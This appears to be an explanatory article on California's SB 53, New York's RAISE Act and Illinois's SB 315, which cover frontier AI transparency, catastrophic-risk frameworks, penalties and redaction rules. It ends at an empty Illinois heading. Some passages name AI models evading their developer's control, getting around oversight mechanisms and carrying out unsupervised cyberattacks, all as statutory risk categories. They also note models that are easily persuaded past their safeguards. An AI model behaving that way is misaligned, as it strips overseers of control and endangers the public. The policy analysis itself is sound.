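# State transparency laws for frontier AI developers in the United States and their effect on voluntary safety frameworks

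## Where did the state laws come from?

State transparency laws for frontier AI developers require the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. Three states have such laws. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. All three laws require a kind of document that AI companies had been writing voluntarily since 2023.

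### Frontier models and the compute threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier model" loosely to mean the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many different applications. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) legally defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. This total, known as "training compute", includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts the model's behaviour).

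The state laws set their threshold by the number of operations used to train a model, mostly because a developer can estimate that number beforehand, when it draws up its budget, and so knows early whether the law will apply. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it is built, or its effect on the world until people are using it. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm a developer's figure from outside. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

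Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, and some recent gains come from extra computing while a model is running, which a training threshold doesn't count. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below the threshold even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack or to persuade to ignore their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

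Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an easily applied first filter. California did add a second test, but it is based on the developer's size. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had crossed even the compute threshold, some of them from OpenAI and xAI, with other major labs likely to follow soon.

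### The promises companies made first

A voluntary safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it promises to do if it finds them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes processes for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk capability threshold, at which point specific assessments and protective measures are required.

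For example, early in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to apply a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, to any model that reached that threshold. In February, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model required them.

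The framework appears to have worked as intended, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, weighed the evidence and decided how to respond. Outsiders learned of the decision because Anthropic chose to tell them.

Frameworks of this kind spread through government encouragement. Before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers asked developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) justified the request partly by public trust. Six companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, published theirs, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI's statement presented what it called a Preparedness Framework. METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements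 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards proved insufficient, but were much vaguer about outside oversight, which the companies said they intended to explore.

Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not yet published a framework promised to do so before a further summit in France in early 2025. Each framework was to describe the risks the company would treat as intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold for intolerable risk, the companies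 promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise was strong but not legally binding. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. They did so in California, though the first attempt at a law failed.

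### The veto of SB 1047 and the report that followed

The first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. It would have required developers to file their safety plans with California's attorney general and made them liable if models under their direct control did harm or put public safety in imminent danger, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed the ability to shut their models down. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists safety duties that began before training, annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

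Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that its rules had to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

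How much SB 1047 differed from the later laws is debatable. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The later laws kept that idea, but California dropped the liability provisions, the shutdown requirement and the audits.

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than sixty responses, and on 17 June released the final California Report, which did not endorse any particular bill.

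In their report, Bommasani and colleagues start from the "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from Bengio's international report. AI changes faster than scientists can study it. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for good evidence, it may be too late. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that produce evidence. AI companies held much of the relevant information and had not shared it freely. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, the average was 47 per cent for risks and 31 per cent for the measures companies take against them.

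The report calls its approach "trust but verify". The state relies on developers' expertise, because nobody knows the models better, but ensures that others can test what developers claim. The report draws this lesson partly from the tobacco and oil industries, whose internal research revealed far more about the harm they caused than the public was told, though it is careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The measures it discusses include published safety practices, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It describes disclosure as the foundation for accountability, but often insufficient without a separate means of verification.

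### From one state to three

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to include the report's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the new requirements as codifying the voluntary commitments to create a level playing field. The worry was that a developer who keeps an expensive promise has to compete with one who does not. The timing also mattered, because shortly before, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

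The legislature gave much the same reason in its findings. It wrote that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The State Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

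Singer and Phillips-Robins note that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits for some AI systems, but legislators removed the requirement before final passage. The removal was awkward because the report behind the bill had made verification half of its slogan. The report's three co-leads praised the law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), but said only that it "moves us towards" their principles. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum penalty also fell, to $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a first offence involving a model with a compute bill of $100 million.

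New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The New York bill had harsher penalties and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments later brought it closer to California's law. Illinois modelled SB 315 on both and added a requirement that companies hire independent auditors, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a state AI law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three statutes now amount to a de facto national standard, since the developers they cover operate in those states and everywhere else. That may be right about the text of the laws, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

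| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Six companies have published safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group releases the final California Report |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act (not in force as of December 2026) |
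| 1 January 2026 | **SB 53 takes effect in California** |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 takes effect, apart from its framework and audit duties |
| 1 January 2028 | SB 315's framework and audit duties begin |

### The bargain, and the objection to it

Under the theory behind the laws, each company decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what safeguards to apply. The state makes the company publish those decisions and then holds it to them, so failing to keep a published commitment can be illegal. SB 53 sets the topics that a framework must address but, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, not the standards or methods a company must adopt. Over time, the published frameworks, test results and incident reports are supposed to show lawmakers which practices work and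 whether stricter rules are necessary.

A company could choose weak rules for itself. If it sets its danger threshold very high, or describes its safeguards so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy them, it can comply fully without protecting anyone. The law might even encourage this, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that even a good promise may go unchecked, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation has different politics but raises a related concern in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It warns that the confidential risk summaries large developers send to the state could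 become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn.

Some of the approach's designers responded in November 2026 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Ziosi and co-authors (2026) argue that rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies, and that developers have much of the expertise needed to write good ones. They call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and they want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The group is not disinterested, since its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and co-author Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic.

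Their reply accepts that a company can write itself weak rules, and treats this as a risk worth taking to get evidence. The argument therefore depends on whether the evidence arrives, whether anyone outside the company can test it, and whether lawmakers then act on it. The two sides also disagree about how far the law provides for verification. Ziosi and co-authors credit the approach with empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 does give officials confidential reports and allows the attorney general to sue over false statements, but it does not require an independent audit, so the critics read the law more accurately on this point.

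### What it would mean to hold a company to account

Arguments about these laws often confuse publishing a document with being answerable for a decision. External accountability here means that people outside a company can see a safety decision, check it, challenge it and impose consequences for it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, outsiders could see its decision to add safeguards because it published its threshold and its reasons. To check that decision, they would have needed enough test results, or enough access to the model, to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. To challenge it, they would have needed a forum, such as a regulator or a court, where the company had to answer objections. A consequence would have been a penalty, an order to change course, or at least enough harm to the company to affect its next decision.

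A law can provide some of the four without the others. It may produce a lot of text that nobody can test, or uncover a broken promise that no official is willing to pursue. Judging the state laws fairly therefore means assessing each of the four separately, and checking which of them each new framework, incident report or lawsuit gives to people outside the company.

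## What does California's law require?

SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. A large frontier developer must publish a statutory framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. How much outsiders can learn from these documents depends on which companies and risks the law covers and how much detail it requires.

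### Who the law covers

A company becomes a frontier developer under California's law as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The law's definition includes anyone who has begun the training and intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations for it.

The law counts computing operations cumulatively across training stages. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. That is under the threshold. If the company then uses another 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing software, the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

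7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The law covers the model because the two stages together exceed the threshold, although neither does alone. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining.

The wording is less clear when one company builds on another's model. The total includes "the original training run" as well as any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up might download a model that somebody else trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^24 of its own. SB 53 doesn't settle whether the original training counts towards the start-up's total. If it does, the start-up becomes a frontier developer after doing only about 2 per cent of the computation itself. Ziosi and co-authors list which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing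 it.

A company is a large frontier developer under SB 53 only if its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $500 million. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue need not come from AI, so a laboratory that took in $60 million last year is a large frontier developer if it belongs to a retailer that took in $900 million. An independent laboratory with $400 million in revenue falls below the threshold, however capable its model is. SB 53 doesn't define "control", so it is uncertain whether the revenue of a technology giant with a big minority stake in a laboratory would count.

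Late amendments narrowed the bill's coverage to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared two days before the Senate's final vote, lists the changes. Before the amendments, the revenue threshold was $100 million and the bill covered some foundation models below the compute threshold. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust coverage by regulation.

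California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. The present test is hard for outsiders to verify because SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish how many operations they used or to announce that the law covers them.

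### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework and the risk summaries only have to deal with catastrophic risk, so anything outside the definition is optional. The definition starts with scale: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. Property can be tangible or intangible. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

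- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Finally, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer must contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model.

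Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must involve both harm on the required scale and one of the listed kinds of conduct. A model that might escape its developer's control and do $10 million of damage therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, and neither does a model that might contribute to thousands of deaths in a way not on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the two requirements as if they were alternatives.

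The list counts expert-level help from a model only for the four kinds of weapon, and counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang attacks a hospital network, asking a model for advice at every step, and does $2 billion of damage. The attack wouldn't qualify, because the criminals oversaw it closely, but the same attack by an unsupervised AI agent would. SB 53 doesn't explain how much supervision is "meaningful", so it's unclear whether an attack would qualify if someone started an agent and checked on it once a day.

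The term "single incident" can be just as awkward to apply. If a model stole $1,000 from each of two million people, it would take $2 billion in total, and a lawyer could argue that the thefts were either one incident or two million separate ones.

One of the definition's four exclusions covers risks from information that people can already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than a foundation model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connects the definition to the California Report's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible. In the committee's example, a search engine might point somebody towards information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information into guidance on making a new one. On this reasoning, a developer can ignore a model's ability to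 repeat published articles, but probably not its ability to turn them into a working plan.

The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. Under the enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. An attack that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion but did $200 million of other damage would therefore fall short of the $1 billion threshold.

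### What the framework has to describe

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, implement it and comply with it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the ten subjects the framework must address.

Three of the requirements concern how a company uses test results to make decisions. The company has to explain what thresholds it uses to identify a model with dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. It may use several tiers, as Anthropic does. It also has to explain what mitigations it applies in response to the results. Finally, it has to describe how it reviews the results and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A good framework would let a reader predict roughly what the company will do if a particular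 test goes badly.

The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check that mitigations work, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to hire any. A company that used only its own staff could presumably comply by saying so. The audits that legislators dropped from the bill would have been held annually from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety document, and would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days of finishing.

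The company must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect its unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by outside hackers or its own employees. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The duty covers only unreleased weights because some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and published weights are no longer secret.

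The framework must also cover a developer's internal use of new models, such as for writing code or running experiments, which can begin long before any customer sees them. It must explain how the developer assesses and manages the catastrophic risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, this is required because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. An earlier draft would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. Under the final law, they publish their general approach in the framework and send confidential summaries of the assessments to Cal OES.

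Four subjects remain, and they are mostly about how the company runs its own process:

- **Standards.** How the company incorporates national and international standards, and best practices on which the industry agrees.
- **Incidents.** How it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.
- **Governance.** What internal arrangements ensure that staff actually carry out the procedures in the framework.
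- **Updates.** When and how it revises the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

The company must review the framework at least once a year, and separate rules apply when it makes a material change.

### A duty to describe, without a required level of safety

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but SB 53 doesn't set a threshold, name a test or require any particular safeguard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

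Two developers with very different safety policies can both comply with SB 53 if they clearly write down their thresholds, mitigations, use of third parties and how they make release decisions, and then do what they wrote. For example, one developer might tighten its safeguards as soon as a model could help a biology undergraduate make a dangerous pathogen, hire outside testers, and refuse to release the model until the safeguards pass. Another might take no special measures until a model could design and produce a new pathogen almost unaided, use only its own testers, and leave the release to its chief executive's judgement.

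Under SB 53, a developer whose tests reveal a catastrophic risk may still release the model if its framework allows it. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature acknowledged this gap when it wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no operative provision of the law imposes a general duty of care.

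The law also requires little detail, or is at least vague about how much. According to CalMatters' bill history, an earlier version required a document describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail". The September 2025 amendments replaced this with the present wording about approaches. A company can describe an approach to biological weapons testing in a paragraph without revealing which tests it runs, what score it would consider worrying or who reads the results, all of which an outsider needs to know to check a decision.

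Ziosi and co-authors treat the level of detail as something California can still shape as it implements the law, but it isn't obvious who would do this. The only regulations SB 53 mentions would let developers follow equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents. The attorney general could argue in court that a framework with very little detail is not a "compliant document", the phrase in the penalty clause, and a judge would then have to decide how much detail is enough. Until that happens, companies have a lot of discretion over how much to write.

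In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would change the law's basic design. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A four-person expert panel drew up the proposals. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they need legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December.

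### What a transparency report contains

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The report does not have to describe the model's dangers. A small developer could release a model it knew to be a serious biological hazard and publish a complete report that didn't mention biology, though it would still have to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

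A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further matters:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
2. the results;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The public might learn from these additions why a company thought a particular model was safe enough to release. But the law requires only summaries, so readers get the company's account of its tests and not the underlying data. The summaries also need to cover only assessments under the company's own framework, so if the framework doesn't call for a test of some capability, there may be no result to summarise. A company is also allowed to report that it used no third-party evaluators.

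Companies can put the information in a system card, the longer report on capabilities and safeguards that many of them already publish at release, instead of producing a separate document. This avoids duplication but does little to help readers compare companies. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, system cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others merely because their developers wrote more or less about them. In its findings, the legislature calls for "standardized" reporting, but SB 53 contains no template, common set of tests or common scale for results, so two reports can satisfy the law and still be impossible to compare.

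### What companies may leave out

A developer may redact its published framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some of these redactions are plainly sensible, such as withholding the questions that came closest to extracting a recipe for nerve gas from a model.

A developer that redacts a passage must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader might see, for example, a note that the company had withheld the details of a test related to chemical weapons on public safety grounds.

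SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a redaction, and it gives readers no procedure for contesting one. SB 1047 would have expressly entitled the attorney general to see the unredacted copy, but SB 53 does not. It requires developers to keep that copy for five years, but an official who wanted it would probably have to use general investigative powers or obtain it in a lawsuit.

Companies can often keep information private more easily by never putting it in the document, because the law requires so little detail. The redaction rules apply to information removed from a document, so a company that leaves it out has nothing to justify and, under this provision at least, nothing to retain. Heavy redaction in a transparency report might even be a good sign, since it would mean that the company had written down something specific enough to hide.

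### The penalty, and who can seek it

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Late amendments reduced that limit from $10 million. Under the text in AGORA, a developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations when, for example, a framework is missing for six months. One maximum penalty would be about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

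Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, not customers, rival companies or victims of AI-enabled attacks, although employees have separate rights to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. SB 53 also overrides city and county laws adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for orders and damages as well as penalties, but SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for the penalty and gives the attorney general no express power to have a dangerous model withdrawn.

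The clause has a further gap. Smaller frontier developers owe several duties under the law, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

| Provision | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a framework | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
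| Send internal-use risk summaries to Cal OES | No | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| **Pay up to $1 million per violation** | **No** | **Yes** |

A smaller developer that published no transparency report would violate SB 53 but wouldn't risk its penalty. SB 53 gives the attorney general no other way to act against the developer, but it leaves other laws in place, and the attorney general might be able to use one of those.

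### One model, from training to release

Suppose the laboratory owned by the retailer begins pretraining its first frontier model in February 2027 and plans from the outset to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Its combined revenue for 2026 was $960 million, so it is a large frontier developer from the first day of training. SB 53 has no grace period and, read literally, requires the laboratory to have its framework on its website by that day.

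In June, with much of the training complete, employees start using the model to write software. The laboratory must follow any rules its framework sets for internal use and send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish anything new, so outsiders may not know that the model exists.

In August the laboratory gives a specialist testing firm access to the model. SB 53 doesn't treat this as deployment, because the main purpose is evaluation, so the laboratory still doesn't have to publish a transparency report. A trial with ten paying customers would count as deployment, because they would be using the model and the law's definition has no minimum number of users.

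The laboratory reviews its test results and safeguards in September, as its framework provides, and decides to release the model. It must publish the transparency report before the release or at the same time. The law doesn't impose a waiting period, and no official has to read the report first. If the laboratory publishes the report on the morning it releases the model, outsiders can criticise its reasons for thinking the model safe only after they could have influenced the decision.

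In December the laboratory trains the model further and prepares an update. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. The laboratory has to apply the test in its own framework, which must explain how it decides whether a change is substantial. If few changes count as substantial under that test, the laboratory may be able to release several updates without publishing a new report. In February its framework is due for an annual review. The laboratory must also keep, until September 2032, any information it redacted from the September report.

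## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ?

The New York and Illinois laws both use much of the text of California's SB 53, but Illinois, which acted later, added an annual audit, while New York's additions mostly concern how the state will run the law. They include an office with power to make rules, a register of developers and their owners, and fees to pay for the work. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is mostly California's text.

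### What New York gave up

The bill that passed in June required large developers to take safety measures as well as describe them. The New York State Senate's text defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, these developers had to publish a safety protocol, give the attorney general the unredacted version on request, keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

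A developer could not release a model that posed a risk of "critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

This ban would have let the state challenge a release decision directly. Suppose a company's tests show that a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the company's own protocol allows the release anyway. Under the June bill, New York could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable, even if the company had followed its protocol. Under the amended law, as in California, the state can act only if the company breaks its framework, makes false statements or fails to file its documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the June bill to SB 53 because it gave the state recourse against a company that failed to protect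 the public.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection to the ban was reasonable, because a company would have had to guess before release how a court might later judge the risk. But the objection doesn't explain all of the cuts, because the duty to keep repeatable test records was fairly specific and was also removed.

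New York's bill faced other pressures. Hochul wanted what she called "a unified benchmark" with California, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and she signed the bill days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assemblymember Alex Bores, complained that technology firms had spent millions of dollars on lobbying.

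Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments repealed the original text and replaced it. The new text dropped the ban on risky releases, the duty to put safeguards in place, the requirement for repeatable test records and the attorney general's express right to the unredacted protocol. Penalties also fell. An earlier New York State Senate draft had set them at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present limits. That draft also required annual independent audits and protected employees who warned of danger, and the amended law does neither.

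The June bill had also covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The amended law doesn't mention distillation, so a company that distils a frontier model using fewer than 10^26 operations may fall outside it.

New York's rewrite broadened its law in a few places. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and added a model's escape from its developer's control to the list of dangerous conduct. Smaller frontier developers now have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also dropped the requirement that a harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. It is now enough that the developer would materially contribute to the harm. However, the rewritten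 law requires less of the largest companies than the original did.

### What New York copied and what it added

New York's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions are close to California's, often word for word. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten subjects, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states mandate as identical. If a company publishes only generalities about biological weapons testing, New York's attorney general could cite the "in detail" requirement against it.

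New York also has an office dedicated to running its law. The statute creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. DIGIT receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries that in California go to Cal OES. Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue for the law's main penalties, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

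DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the law. It can also consider requiring companies to report or publish more, and the statute's examples include information after a critical safety incident and copies of frameworks sent directly to the office. These powers are probably the most important difference from California, where only the legislature can fill most of the gaps in SB 53. DIGIT could plausibly define a "substantially modified" model or specify how much detail a framework needs. Setting a maximum acceptable risk or ordering a particular safeguard would be much harder, because its extra powers concern information.

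A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the law's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, as well as anyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 per cent, so one whose largest shareholder owns 40 per cent may have no owner to list. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model is transferred.

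DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. This partly avoids a problem with California's law, which leaves outsiders to guess which companies it covers. The statute doesn't require DIGIT to publish the names of the developers' owners, but a private laboratory would have to tell the state if a large technology company held a 15 per cent stake in it.

A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The attorney general might also argue that the disclosure statement is a required document and seek up to $1 million for not filing it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that didn't register.

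The fees are meant to cover all the costs of running the law, in "pro rata" shares. The statute doesn't specify the basis for those shares, and with so few companies covered, the choice could matter. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each, but if shares were based on revenue, the biggest would pay most of the total. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million from outside the fees, will evaluate AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks.

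The larger penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit stays at $1 million even for repeat violations. New York's statute doesn't explain when a violation counts as "subsequent", so it is unclear whether a company that leaves a defective framework online for a second year has committed a second violation or continued the first.

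### What Illinois changed

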